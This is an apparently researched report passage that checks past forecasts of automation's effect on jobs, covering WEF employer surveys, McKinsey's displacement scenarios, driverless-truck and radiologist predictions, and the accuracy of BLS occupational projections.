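Telemarketers are a better example, since half of their jobs disappeared from 2019 to 2024. Frey and Osborne expected telemarketers, travel agents and call-centre operators to vanish, but gave no dates. Over the same five years, employment of customer service representatives fell by 7%, while employment of reservation agents and travel clerks rose by 3%.

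## Job forecasts from surveys of employers and consultants' scenarios

Exposure scores don't measure whether employers will buy the machines. One way to find out is to ask them. The World Economic Forum (WEF), which runs the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, has surveyed employers for five *Future of Jobs* reports since 2016. Each report forecasts how many jobs employers will cut and create over the next four or five years.

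### From 15 million workers to 75 million lost jobs

The 2018 report has the best-known numbers. Between November 2017 and July 2018, the World Economic Forum circulated an online questionnaire through its members and regional partners. It sought replies from leading companies, including some of each country's 100 largest employers. The 313 companies that replied had more than 15 million workers in total, and most respondents were heads of human resources. The survey left out small firms and informal work, such as street trading.

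Respondents estimated how the make-up of their workforce would change by 2022. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018), they expected to cut 0.98 million jobs and add 1.74 million. The WEF then scaled these numbers up:

jobs lost = share of jobs lost in the surveyed firms × people working in large firms worldwide

For the second term, it multiplied the International Labour Organization's (ILO) estimates of employment outside farming by the share of workers in large firms, which it assumed would stay constant.

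The size of that second term can be calculated from the published results. The surveyed firms expected to lose 0.98 million of their 15 million jobs, or 6.5%, and 75 million is 6.5% of about 1.15 billion. They expected to gain 1.74 million jobs, or 11.6%, and 133 million is 11.6% of the same 1.15 billion. Each surveyed worker therefore stands for about 76 others.

The base looks too big. It is roughly half of all non-farm workers, and the ILO estimated in 2018 that about half of non-farm workers were informal. For the base to be right, nearly every formal worker in the world, including civil servants and the staff of small shops, would have to work for a large firm. The WEF's press release, *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), applies the same 75 million and 133 million to only the 20 economies in the survey, which makes the base even harder to explain.

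The World Economic Forum called these figures "one set of estimates" from a range and advised caution, but the press release put the net gain of 58 million jobs in its headline.

### Why nobody can check the 75 million

Statistical offices count how many people hold each kind of job but don't record why a job disappeared. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks and buys software that does the work of 30. Ten clerks retire and the insurer doesn't replace them, fifteen move to other work in the company, and five lose their jobs. The business also grows, and the insurer hires 20 more clerks. The official count falls from 100 to 90, although the software displaced 30 jobs and the insurer dismissed five people.

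Ordinary turnover also hides the effect. In the United States alone, more than 60 million people leave or lose a job in a typical year, so 75 million worldwide over four years would not stand out.

The WEF did not go back to the same 313 companies in 2022 to ask how many jobs they had cut. Each edition of its survey has a new sample and often a new scope, and the forecasts have swung widely.

| Edition | Forecast for | Jobs lost (millions) | Jobs created (millions) | Net (millions) |
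|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 7.1 | 2.1 | −5 |
| 2018 | 2022 | 75 | 133 | +58 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 85 | 97 | +12 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 83 | 69 | −14 |
| 2025 | 2030 | 92 | 170 | +78 |

The WEF said the outlook for job creation improved between 2016 and 2018 because businesses better understood the opportunities of technology. That can't explain why expected losses also grew more than tenfold. A change of method is a more likely reason.

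In 2020, the World Economic Forum's *Forecasts for Labour Market Evolution in 2020-2025* reported that companies expected declining roles to shrink by 6.4% of their workforce and emerging roles to grow by 5.7%, a small net loss. Yet the worldwide estimate is a net gain of 12 million jobs. A gain is impossible if both percentages apply to the same number of workers, so scaling up the survey results seems to have turned a loss into a gain.

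Not all of these jobs are lost to machines. In 2023 employers saw slow growth, supply shortages and the rising cost of living as the biggest threats to jobs. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) attributes only 9 million of the 92 million losses, and 11 million of the gains, to AI and information processing. The largest single gain is 35 million farm workers, almost half of the net increase. The WEF got this number by applying the expectations of large employers to more than 200 million farm workers, most of whom don't work for such employers. Farming's share of world employment has also been falling for decades.

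### The 2016 forecast for 2020

The first forecast was for a net loss of five million jobs by 2020 across 15 economies and country groups with about 65% of the world's workforce. The loss was equal to only about 0.25% of the roughly 2 billion workers in those economies. The World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) warned that it threatened "ever-growing unemployment" unless governments and businesses acted.

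The ILO estimates that about 3.2 billion people had work in 2015 and about 100 million more did in 2019. In 2020 the pandemic destroyed over 100 million jobs. Each change is at least twenty times the five million jobs that technology and the other trends were forecast to destroy, so the forecast can't be scored from the world total.

Parts of the WEF's forecast can be checked. It expected more jobs to be lost than gained everywhere except Mexico, Turkey, Britain, the United States and the group of South-East Asian countries, but Australia, France, Germany and Japan all had more people in work in 2019 than in 2015. Employers also expected healthcare to lose more jobs than any other industry, but health employment in the United States kept growing until the pandemic.

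Employers made better forecasts about office work. They expected it to account for two-thirds of all job losses, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2016). Clerical jobs did badly, but this was easy to predict after years of weak growth in routine office work.

Employers were slower to notice new developments. In 2018 they expected demand for customer service workers to grow by 2022, but US employment in that occupation fell between 2019 and 2024. By the 2025 edition, they expected customer service to be among the occupations losing the most jobs. In 2023 they expected the number of graphic designers to grow moderately, but two years later, after image generators had become widely used, they expected it to decline rapidly.

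### The share of tasks that machines do

In the WEF's surveys, employers also estimated how much of their companies' work machines already did and how much machines would do a few years later. The forecasts can be checked, at least until 2023.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% in 2022, more than half in 2025 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% in 2025 |
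| 2023 | 34% | 42% in 2027 |

In 2018, employers forecast that machines would do 42% of the work in 2022. The share was 34% in the survey of 2022 and 2023. That is a near miss under the 30% rule, but the rule is too lenient here because machines already did 29% of the work in 2018. Employers expected the share to rise by 13 percentage points, and it rose by five. A forecast of no change would have been off by five points, compared with eight for the employers.

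In 2023 employers forecast that machines' share would reach 42% in 2027, the level that employers surveyed in 2018 had forecast for 2022. If the share kept growing at its 2018 to 2023 pace of about one percentage point a year, it would not reach 42% until about 2031.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* said that automation had grown less than employers expected, and noted that the 2020 survey took place during lockdowns, when expectations were high. The lockdowns are at most half of the explanation, because employers had been just as over-optimistic in 2018.

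### What changed in 2025

The forecasts for 2025 can now be checked, but the WEF has changed its categories. Earlier editions divided work between people and machines. The 2025 edition, based on a 2024 survey, added a category for work they do together. It reported that people did 47% of tasks mainly by themselves, technology did 22%, and the two did 30% together.

Machines' share on the old scale depends on how much of the shared work counts as theirs:

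- If none of it does, they did 22%.
- If half of it does, they did 37%.
- If all of it does, they did 52%.

The 2018 forecast of more than half is correct only on the last reading, which counts work shared by people and machines as done entirely by machines. On the middle reading, the 2020 forecast of 47% was ten points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been four points too low. Both forecasts were probably wrong, but this is uncertain because the survey question changed.

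The old question was also flawed, because it assumed that people do only the work that machines can't. In 2023 the World Economic Forum asked employers what proportion of the time spent on a task "cannot be automated" and was "thus spent by your human workforce". A company whose staff still typed in invoices by hand, although software could read them, had no right answer to give, because people were spending time that could be automated. Some employers may have reported what machines could do (exposure) and others what machines did (adoption).

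The sample also grew, from 20 economies in 2018 to 45 in 2023. If the added economies were poorer and less automated, the real increase in machines' share was larger than five points, and the employers' forecasts were somewhat more accurate than they look.

### McKinsey's 400 to 800 million

Consultants' scenarios start with the technology and then consider employers' decisions. The most quoted job forecast of this kind is *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, published in December 2017 by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm. It estimated that automation could displace 400 to 800 million people by 2030.

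McKinsey's researchers broke about 800 occupations down into some 2,000 activities and then estimated four things:

1. When machines would have the abilities each activity needs.
2. When engineers would turn those abilities into a working product.
3. When that product would cost less than the workers, which happens sooner in countries with high wages.
4. How fast employers would adopt it, based on how quickly earlier technologies had spread.

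In McKinsey's fastest scenario, which assumed early dates at every step, machines take over 30% of the hours that people worked in 2016. The share is almost zero in the slowest scenario, which assumed late dates, and 15% at the midpoint. McKinsey converted these hours into full-time workers, so with a workforce of about 2.7 billion, 15% came to about 400 million people and 30% to about 800 million.

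The famous range therefore runs from the midpoint to the fastest scenario and leaves out the slower half. *The Future of Work When Machines Take It Over* (Campus Technology, 2018) gave the full range as "almost zero" to a third of work activities. The slowest scenario displaced about 10 million workers, and the fastest displaced 80 times as many. Only the displacement of more than 800 million workers could prove all the scenarios wrong. Similarly, McKinsey's 2015 crash forecast said "up to", so only a result above its maximum could prove it wrong.

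The midpoint can serve as a point forecast. Under the 30% rule, that forecast would be a near miss or better if machines displaced between 280 and 520 million people by 2030. Nobody will be able to count the displaced people, for the same reasons that nobody could count the WEF's 75 million.

McKinsey's forecast for hours is a little easier to test. In the WEF's 2018 survey, people did 71% of the work, so automating 15% of that, McKinsey's midpoint, would raise machines' share by about 11 percentage points. If machines' share keeps rising by a point a year, it will grow by about that much between 2018 and 2029. McKinsey's midpoint is therefore plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a survey of large firms with an ambiguous question.

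Converting automated hours into displaced workers is much more doubtful. If machines take over 15% of each person's tasks in an office of 20, the manager can dismiss three people, or keep all 20 and have them do more. McKinsey's conversion gives three displaced workers in both cases. The WEF's 2018 report cites McKinsey's finding that machines could do more than 70% of the tasks in only about a quarter of occupations, so in most jobs employers would still need people for the remaining tasks. McKinsey also expected rising incomes, ageing populations and investment to create 555 to 890 million jobs by 2030, more than its scenarios displaced, but news reports mostly quoted the losses.

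### Gartner, Forrester and Bain

Some consultancies gave one number and one date, and those dates have passed.

In October 2014 Peter Sondergaard, head of research at the technology adviser Gartner, forecast that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025. Even if all of those jobs had been among the 47% that Frey and Osborne called high-risk, employers would have had to cut about 70% of that group (33 / 47). The employment data in the previous section show nothing close to that, so the forecast was far too high. In December 2017 Gartner instead forecast that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs by 2020 and create 2.3 million. That forecast cannot be checked because both numbers are gross rather than net.

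Forrester, a rival of Gartner, forecast in 2016 that robots, by which it meant mainly software, would eliminate 6% of US jobs by 2021, beginning with customer service. That is about 9 million jobs in five years, more than twice the number that manufacturing lost between 1990 and 2007. The forecast was almost certainly wrong. Nobody measured the gross loss here either, but a loss that large should have caused a break in employment trends, and Handel looked for one and did not find it.

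The consultancy Bain expected humanoid robots to reach the market in the early 2020s and to create a strong business case for automating work in restaurant kitchens and bars, according to a note in the WEF's 2018 report. The date was slightly too early, as the first paid contracts for humanoid robots came in about 2024, in warehouses. The forecast for restaurants did not come true, because people still do nearly all the work in kitchens and bars.

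### Advisers and the people who decide

Most of these forecasters, or their backers, earn money from the change they predict. Gartner and Forrester sell research to companies that are choosing technology, and McKinsey and Bain advise on automation. Partners in the WEF's 2016 jobs project included the staffing companies Adecco and ManpowerGroup, the education company Pearson, and the software makers SAP, Workday and Microsoft. Such companies gain when employers believe that big changes are close and that they need help to prepare, and every WEF report recommends retraining.

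This interest is probably not the main reason that nearly all the forecasts that can be checked predicted faster change than occurred. Robot forecasts in the 1980s were also too high, and the highest came from an academic economist, not from the industry's trade association. The employers who overestimated automation in the WEF's surveys weren't selling anything to the WEF's readers either. They were probably reporting their plans, and companies often plan to automate more than they manage to.

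The WEF's partners also have no simple motive for scaremongering. A staffing company, for example, gains little from a forecast of mass unemployment and more from one in which many jobs disappear and many others appear. The 2023 and 2025 editions both forecast this kind of turnover, with job losses and gains adding up to 23% and 22% of all jobs, although the first forecast a net loss and the second a large net gain.

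Surveying employers has an advantage over scoring occupations, because employers decide whether to buy the machines. In 2018, half of the employers surveyed expected automation to reduce their full-time workforce by 2022, while 38% expected to add staff in new, more productive roles. Exposure scores don't include this information. But heads of human resources don't usually choose the technology, and few companies have firm plans five years ahead. In 2016, only 7% of respondents named AI as a top trend for their industry, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report*. In 2025, 86% expected AI and information processing to transform their business, though the question was somewhat different.

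Employers know much more about the present than about the future. Their estimates of the share of work that machines already did (29%, then 33%, then 34%) were more useful than their forecasts, because they showed slow growth when most forecasters expected fast growth. The WEF changed the question in 2025, which broke the series just as generative AI was spreading through offices.

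## Truck drivers, radiologists and official occupational projections

Forecasts about a single occupation can be checked because statisticians regularly count the people in it, whereas nobody can count the jobs that machines displace worldwide. In the mid-2010s, forecasters often named truck drivers and radiologists among the first workers whom AI would replace. Driverless trucks arrived later than forecast and software that finds disease in medical images arrived roughly on time, but neither occupation had shrunk by the latest counts.

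### What the truck forecasts assumed

In May 2017 economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that self-driving vehicles could eliminate 25,000 American driving jobs a month at the peak of the change, or 300,000 a year, most of them in trucking. The full impact was "several decades away", according to the CNBC story reposted as Slashdot's *Self-Driving Cars Could Cost America's Professional Drivers Up To 25,000 Jobs*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* gives the starting date as about 25 years ahead, or the early 2040s.

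The date in the Goldman forecast has therefore not yet arrived. That date was easy to miss because CBS News' *How Self-Driving Technology Could Cost Jobs* opened with the possibility that trucks might have nobody behind the wheel "in the near future".

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, used much nearer dates in *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017). It expected Europe and the United States to need 6.4 million truck drivers in 2030, and estimated that 3.4 to 4.4 million of those jobs would become redundant if hauliers adopted driverless trucks quickly. *Driverless trucks* (2017), a press release from IRU, the hauliers' association that helped pay for the work, described this as a 50% to 70% fall in demand for drivers.

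The Forum had good economic reasons to expect fast adoption. Drivers account for 35% to 45% of the cost of road freight in Europe, and the Forum thought driverless trucks could cut operating costs by about 30%. Hauliers also replace their trucks after three to ten years, so old trucks would delay the change less than old cars would. But nobody knew when driverless trucks would be ready, and the Forum wrote four scenarios, which it said were "not probabilistic forecasts".

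| Scenario | Long-distance routes | Cities | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No driverless trucks on public roads for 20 years | None | Wrong |
| Conservative | A few routes from 2030 | A few from 2033 | Started earlier than this |
| Regulated | All routes from 2028 | From 2030 | Not yet due |
| Disruptive | Half of all routes from 2021 | From 2022 | Missed |

Aurora, the developer that had switched from cars to trucks, began regular driverless freight runs on Texas highways in 2025. That was four years after the disruptive scenario's date and five years before the conservative one's, but the trucks ran on very few routes. The estimate of 3.4 to 4.4 million jobs assumed quick adoption, which hasn't happened so far. For it to come true as an unconditional forecast for 2030, hauliers would have to do without more than half of their drivers within four years.

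Experts' forecasts were also too early. In a 2014 survey that the Forum cites, 220 self-described experts gave a median date of 2020 for the arrival of Level 4 vehicles on US freeways. If Aurora's launch counts as the arrival, the delay factor is 1.8.

### Trucks and drivers since 2017

The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) economists Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*. The BLS projects 89,300 more drivers from 2024 to 2034, which ACTE, an association for vocational education, lists among the largest increases.

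Driverless trucks now operate commercially, but on a tiny scale. Mogg (2026) reported in October, in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, that some of the self-driving trucks on Texas roads have no backup driver. Volvo and its partners also launched a service in Texas that autumn, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). In August, California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, had sued days earlier to have the state's rules repealed.

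*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles autonomously by June 2026, and that one haulier had agreed to buy 500 vehicles with Aurora's system. A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so four or five drivers would cover about that distance in a year. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that Aurora's manufacturing partner aims to be building 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. Even if each truck did the work of three people, a year's production would replace 3,000 drivers, or about 0.14% of the total.

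The forecasters' main error was expecting driverless trucks too soon, and adoption has had little time to follow. Their predictions of job losses remain almost untested, but there are signs that some forecasters overstated those too. The often-quoted figure of three million truck drivers includes delivery drivers and people who drive cement mixers, whose work differs a great deal from long-distance motorway driving. Fox Business' *Highest-paid truck drivers may be replaced by autonomous vehicles* reports that the sociologist Steve Viscelli looked at particular kinds of trucking and estimated that driverless trucks could eliminate nearly 300,000 jobs over 25 years. Goldman expected that many job losses in a single year at the peak, although its figure also covered bus and taxi drivers.

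### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, neural networks would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. A paper in a leading radiology journal also warned that the specialty might not exist in a few years.

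The number of American radiologists who mainly treat patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019, according to the American Medical Association. Their share of all doctors who mainly treat patients fell from 4.35% to 4.26%, but that decline had begun by 2014. In 2025, US hospitals offered a record 1,208 residency places in diagnostic radiology. Radiologists' average pay was then about $520,000, 48% more than ten years earlier, not adjusted for inflation. Demand for scans kept rising, and hospitals complained of a shortage of people to read them.

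AI software did match or beat radiologists at spotting particular diseases in many published tests. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Many radiologists still weren't using AI, however. In a 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members, 48% of respondents used it in their work, up from 20% in 2018.

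Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation, because jobs also grew at hospitals that used the tools heavily. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had more than 250 AI models in its radiology department. It also had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016.

Hinton's forecast went most wrong in treating the automation of one task as the loss of a job. Besides reading images, radiologists advise other doctors, supervise scans, perform procedures and talk to patients. In one study of three hospitals, they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software halved that time, it would save 18% of a radiologist's day, and each radiologist could handle 1 / (1 − 0.18) = 1.22 times as many cases. If the number of scans grew by 2% a year, after ten years the hospital would need as many radiologists as before.

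In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That fairly describes his forecast of AI's capabilities, but it doesn't justify his advice. Doctors who started a radiology residency in 2016 finished around 2021, when there were more vacancies and better pay than before.

### How the BLS projects occupations

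The BLS publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations. Careers advisers, students and state governments use them to plan training. BLS's *Employment Projections* describes a method that has stayed much the same since the late 1970s and has six steps:

1. Analysts estimate the future labour force from population forecasts and the share of each age group that works.
2. A model of the whole economy turns this into national output, on the assumption that the target year has full employment.
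3. Analysts divide that output among the goods and services that households, firms, governments and foreigners buy.
4. An input-output table of the kind Leontief invented shows how much each industry must produce to supply them.
5. Equations based on past output, wages and prices, with a trend for technology, give the number of jobs in each industry.
6. A table of about 300 industries and the occupations they employ divides those jobs among occupations.

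The last step amounts to a simple sum:

jobs in an occupation = the sum, over all industries, of (jobs in the industry × the occupation's share of them)

Suppose insurers employ 1,000 people, of whom 10% are clerks, and hospitals employ 2,000, of whom 2% are clerks. Together they employ 100 + 40 = 140 clerks. Analysts expect insurers to grow to 1,100 people and hospitals to 2,400, but they expect new software to cut clerks to 8% of insurers' staff. The projection is 88 + 48 = 136 clerks, a small fall even though both industries grow.

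Analysts adjust an occupation's share by hand after reading the trade press, interviewing experts and studying past data. They look for outsourcing, higher productivity, changes in what an industry produces, work that moves to another occupation, and machines that take over tasks.

The BLS projections are conditional forecasts, which assume that the size of the labour force largely determines the total number of jobs. Under this method, automation can move people from one occupation to another but can't cause mass unemployment, so the projected total is not evidence against mass unemployment.

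### How accurate the projections have been

The BLS compares its projections with what happened and with a deliberately crude alternative, in which every occupation keeps its base-year share of all jobs. In the example above, clerks have 140 of 3,000 jobs, so this rule gives them 163 of the future 3,500. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, covers 2014 to 2024. The table adds BLS results for 2012 to 2022 and 2008 to 2018.

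| | 2008–18 | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth or decline projected correctly | 78% | 77% | 86% |
| Projected job growth | 10.1% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Actual job growth | 6.7% | 13.2% | 12.9% |
| Occupations where the BLS was closer | 413 | 432 | 475 |
| Occupations where constant shares were closer | 324 | 316 | 345 |
| BLS's total error compared with constant shares | 7% smaller | 4% smaller | 7% smaller |

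The percentages in the first row overstate forecasting skill, because most occupations grow in most decades. Of the 22 major occupational groups, 18 grew between 2014 and 2024, so a forecast that every group would grow would have been right for 82% of them. For 2008 to 2018, the BLS also projected which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole, and was right only 52% of the time.

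The comparison with constant shares is more informative. The BLS projections were more accurate than constant shares for about 57% of occupations and reduced the total error by 4% to 7%. For 2014 to 2024, the BLS still put about one job in ten in the wrong occupation. Extending each occupation's recent trend would be a harder benchmark to beat than constant shares, but the BLS does not include it in these evaluations.

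The BLS method improves most on assuming constant job shares where change is slow and steady. For office and administrative work, which has shrunk as a share of jobs for decades, the BLS's error for 2014 to 2024 was 1.44 percentage points, compared with 2.07 for constant shares. For factory work it was 0.29, compared with 0.84. For transport and warehouse work, the BLS did worse than constant shares in all three periods. It projected a slight fall from 2008 to 2018 in the number of people moving freight and stock by hand, but the number rose by 27.5%, partly because of online shopping.

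The BLS usually predicts the direction of employment changes correctly but underestimates their size. Veneri (1997) found that the projections for 1984 to 1995 had the right direction for all nine major occupational groups, but that the growth rates for detailed occupations were too conservative. The largest errors were in projecting how the mix of occupations within industries would change, the part that reflects technology most directly. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimates that the projections have understated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. For data scientists, the BLS projected growth of 23%, but actual growth was 553%.

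### The 2022 study of occupations at risk

In 2022 the BLS published a study of occupations that well-known books and papers on automation had used as examples of jobs in danger. It sorted them into two groups. Ten, including truck drivers, interpreters, fast-food workers, janitors and financial advisers, faced a threat mainly from new robots and AI. Older computer technology had already affected another 17, including cashiers, telemarketers, programmers and loan officers. The study covered radiologists separately.

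| Occupations | Growth 1999–2009 | Projected growth 2008–18 | Actual growth 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten threatened mainly by AI and robots | 10.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| 17 also affected by older computers | 7.1% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| Both groups together | 8.5% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| All US occupations | 10.5% | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | −0.5% | 12.9% | 8.9% |
| Customer service representatives | 22.7% | 17.7% | 32.0% |
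| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |

The first column comes from a different data series that leaves out self-employed people, so only large differences between the decades mean much.

The first group grew twice as fast as the economy, though it should have slowed down if AI had begun to replace people in the 2010s. The study concluded that job loss had not generally accelerated or broken with earlier trends, and that the losses mostly continued older ones. The tests of exposure scores described earlier support the same conclusion.

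The total for both groups was 0.3 percentage points below the projection, but large errors had cancelled out. The BLS expected almost no change for programmers, but two in five of their jobs disappeared. The BLS attributes most of the occupation's decline to work moving abroad. The study also compared the losses with a 47% fall in jobs, which Frey and Osborne had not forecast. Its job counts end in 2019, before generative AI, so it tested predictions about the AI of the 2010s.

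### Occupations that did decline

Technology has shrunk many occupations, often by more than the BLS expected. The 2022 study found 81 occupations that lost more than 45% of their jobs between 1999 and 2018. Data-entry clerks fell from 520,000 to 175,000, word processors and typists from 271,000 to 53,000, and telephone operators from 51,000 to 5,000. Trade contributed to some of the other declines, such as the one in sewing machine operators.

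Together, the 81 occupations lost 4.4 million jobs, equal to 3.8% of all jobs in 1999, while total employment grew by 19 million over the same years. Forecasts of severe job losses were accurate for typists, but most occupations that collapse are small.

Automation can take a long time to reduce employment, as it did with bank tellers. Cash machines spread from the 1970s onwards, yet the number of tellers kept growing for decades because cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more. Economists often cited tellers as proof that automation need not destroy jobs. Then customers began to bank on their phones and needed branches less, and the number of American tellers fell from roughly 550,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023.

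The BLS's best example of foresight is its projection for photographic process workers, who developed and printed film. In the mid-2000s its data showed no decline in their employment, but its analysts saw that digital cameras were replacing film and projected a 23.6% fall from 2004 to 2014. Employment fell 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800, almost three times the projected decline.

Machovec and colleagues contrast this with truck drivers, for whom the BLS made no adjustment in the 2010s because it correctly expected regulation and safety concerns to delay driverless trucks. The cases differed in evidence of adoption, since shops were already selling digital cameras in large numbers while nobody was selling driverless trucks.

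### How the BLS treats AI now

The BLS applies the same rule to AI, adjusting an occupation's share only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. According to the BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, most of these changes affect computing, the arts and media, business administration and legal services.

BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, projects that the number of jobs will rise by 5.9 million, or 3.5%, between 2025 and 2035. Office and administrative occupations are projected to lose 752,100 jobs, or 4%, partly because of AI, while computing and mathematical occupations grow by 7.3%. Some individual occupations have much steeper projected declines, including 26% for data-entry clerks and 34% for word processors and typists, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

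The BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* rates how exposed each of 831 occupations is to AI, from low to very high. It combines three published estimates of what AI could do with two records of what people use AI for, based on Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The BLS warns that a high rating is not a forecast of job losses. The three estimates assume the AI of mid-2023 or earlier, so they are already out of date.

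Some occupations may now be changing faster. Employment in 18 occupations that the BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Customer service representatives, whose number had grown by almost a third between 2008 and 2018, lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8%, over the same 12 months, the Daily Herald reported. One year's figures can't separate the effect of AI from those of a weak job market or work moving abroad, but the BLS now also projects a decline in customer service jobs.

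The BLS says its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advanced much faster than it has in the past. For example, if an occupation has been shrinking by 1% a year and AI raises that to 10%, only 35 of every 100 jobs would remain after ten years, compared with 90 under the old trend. Analysts could correct the projection only if they had evidence of the change before it appeared in the job counts, as they did for film processing.

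Because the BLS projections assume full employment, a faster rise in productivity across all industries would increase projected output but not change the projected number of jobs. The method could in principle reflect productivity rising faster in some industries than in others, but the BLS says it has no data to base the differences on and that guesses would be "highly speculative". It publishes new projections every year, so later editions can take a faster decline into account once it shows up in the job counts.

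## Which forecasters and methods came closest

The BLS usually forecast the direction of employment changes correctly, while carmakers promised driverless cars years too early. The table below compares their records with those of other forecasters, counting the main forecasts from the earlier sections that included a date or a number.

| Forecasters | Method | Typical horizon | Usual error | Verdicts |
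|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of driverless cars and robots | Their own plans and targets | 1 to 5 years | Too early, with delay factors from 1.3 to at least 7 | 5 met, 2 near misses, about 30 missed, 4 not yet due |
| Consultancies, investment analysts and think tanks | Scenarios, cost models, judgement | 5 to 15 years | Too much too soon; robot numbers 2 to 3 times too high | 1 near miss, 11 missed, 5 not yet due |
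| Academics and polls of experts | Judgement, surveys, counts of machines | 6 to 20 years | Too much too soon; robot numbers up to 6.6 times too high | 1 near miss, 5 missed, 11 not yet due |
| Employers in the WEF's surveys | Estimates for their own firms | 4 to 5 years | Expected machines' share of work to rise 13 points; it rose 5 | 1 near miss, 1 not yet due; job totals cannot be scored |
| Regulators | Crash records or tests, multiplied by expected use | Until every car has the device | Small for stability control, about double for airbags | 2 met, 3 near misses, 1 missed, 2 not yet due |
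| Official statisticians | Trends, a model of the economy, analysts' adjustments | 10 years | Right direction, too little change | Direction right for 77% to 86% of occupations |
| Sceptics (Brooks on cars) | Judgement, mostly as "no earlier than" dates | 3 to 14 years | Right about carmakers, too slow about taxis | 2 missed, 16 holding or not yet due |

Two of the developers' five correct forecasts are Waymo's promises of new cities. The other three came true only because of other companies' cars.

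The sample is not random. Newspapers repeat bold predictions more than dull ones, and one document can supply several entries. RethinkX's 2017 report accounts for four of the eleven misses in its row. The counts are too small to rank the groups precisely. Of the forecasts that have come due, five of the regulators' six were met or narrowly missed, compared with one of the academics' six. If the two groups were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Five of the regulators' six forecasts also concern one device, electronic stability control.

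### Studies that scored many forecasts

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a large collection of forecasts to test whether nine features, including method, subject and horizon, affected accuracy. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Expert judgement was best for predicting whether an event would happen, and numerical methods for predicting when.

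The team had verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A larger sample of 1,055 forecasts, completed in 2012, showed the same two patterns.

Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 for *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). The predictions came from works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them, giving partial credit when a technology did only some of what the forecaster had described. The average score was 0.76 out of 1.

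| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as a hit | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310 in all | Up to 10 years | Event within 30% of the time span | 38% to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 in all | 11 years or more | Event within 30% of the time span | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Event within 30% of the time span, or inside the stated range | 35% |
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Judges' average rating was "good" or better | About 45% |
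| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 29 years | Technology works somewhere in the world | 76% |

Different definitions of a correct forecast probably explain much of the spread between 14% and 76%. Kott and Perconti accepted a prediction if anyone in the world had demonstrated a working system, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally, no matter how widely armies had adopted it. They also removed hedges, so "possible if research goes well" became "will be available". Under their rule, Ford's and BMW's targets for 2021 would count as correct, because by then Waymo was running driverless taxis and Honda had leased out its Level 3 cars. Investors who expected Ford itself to sell the cars would have counted its target as a miss.

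Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil have credited him with 86% accuracy. Luu scored the same list of predictions and got 7%.

The effect of horizon is less clear than Fye and colleagues' figures suggest. In Mullins's later study, forecasts for ten years ahead were right 34% of the time, those for 11 to 20 years 33%, and longer ones 36%. One reason may be that forecasts could miss by up to 30% of their horizon and still count as right, which allows three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one.

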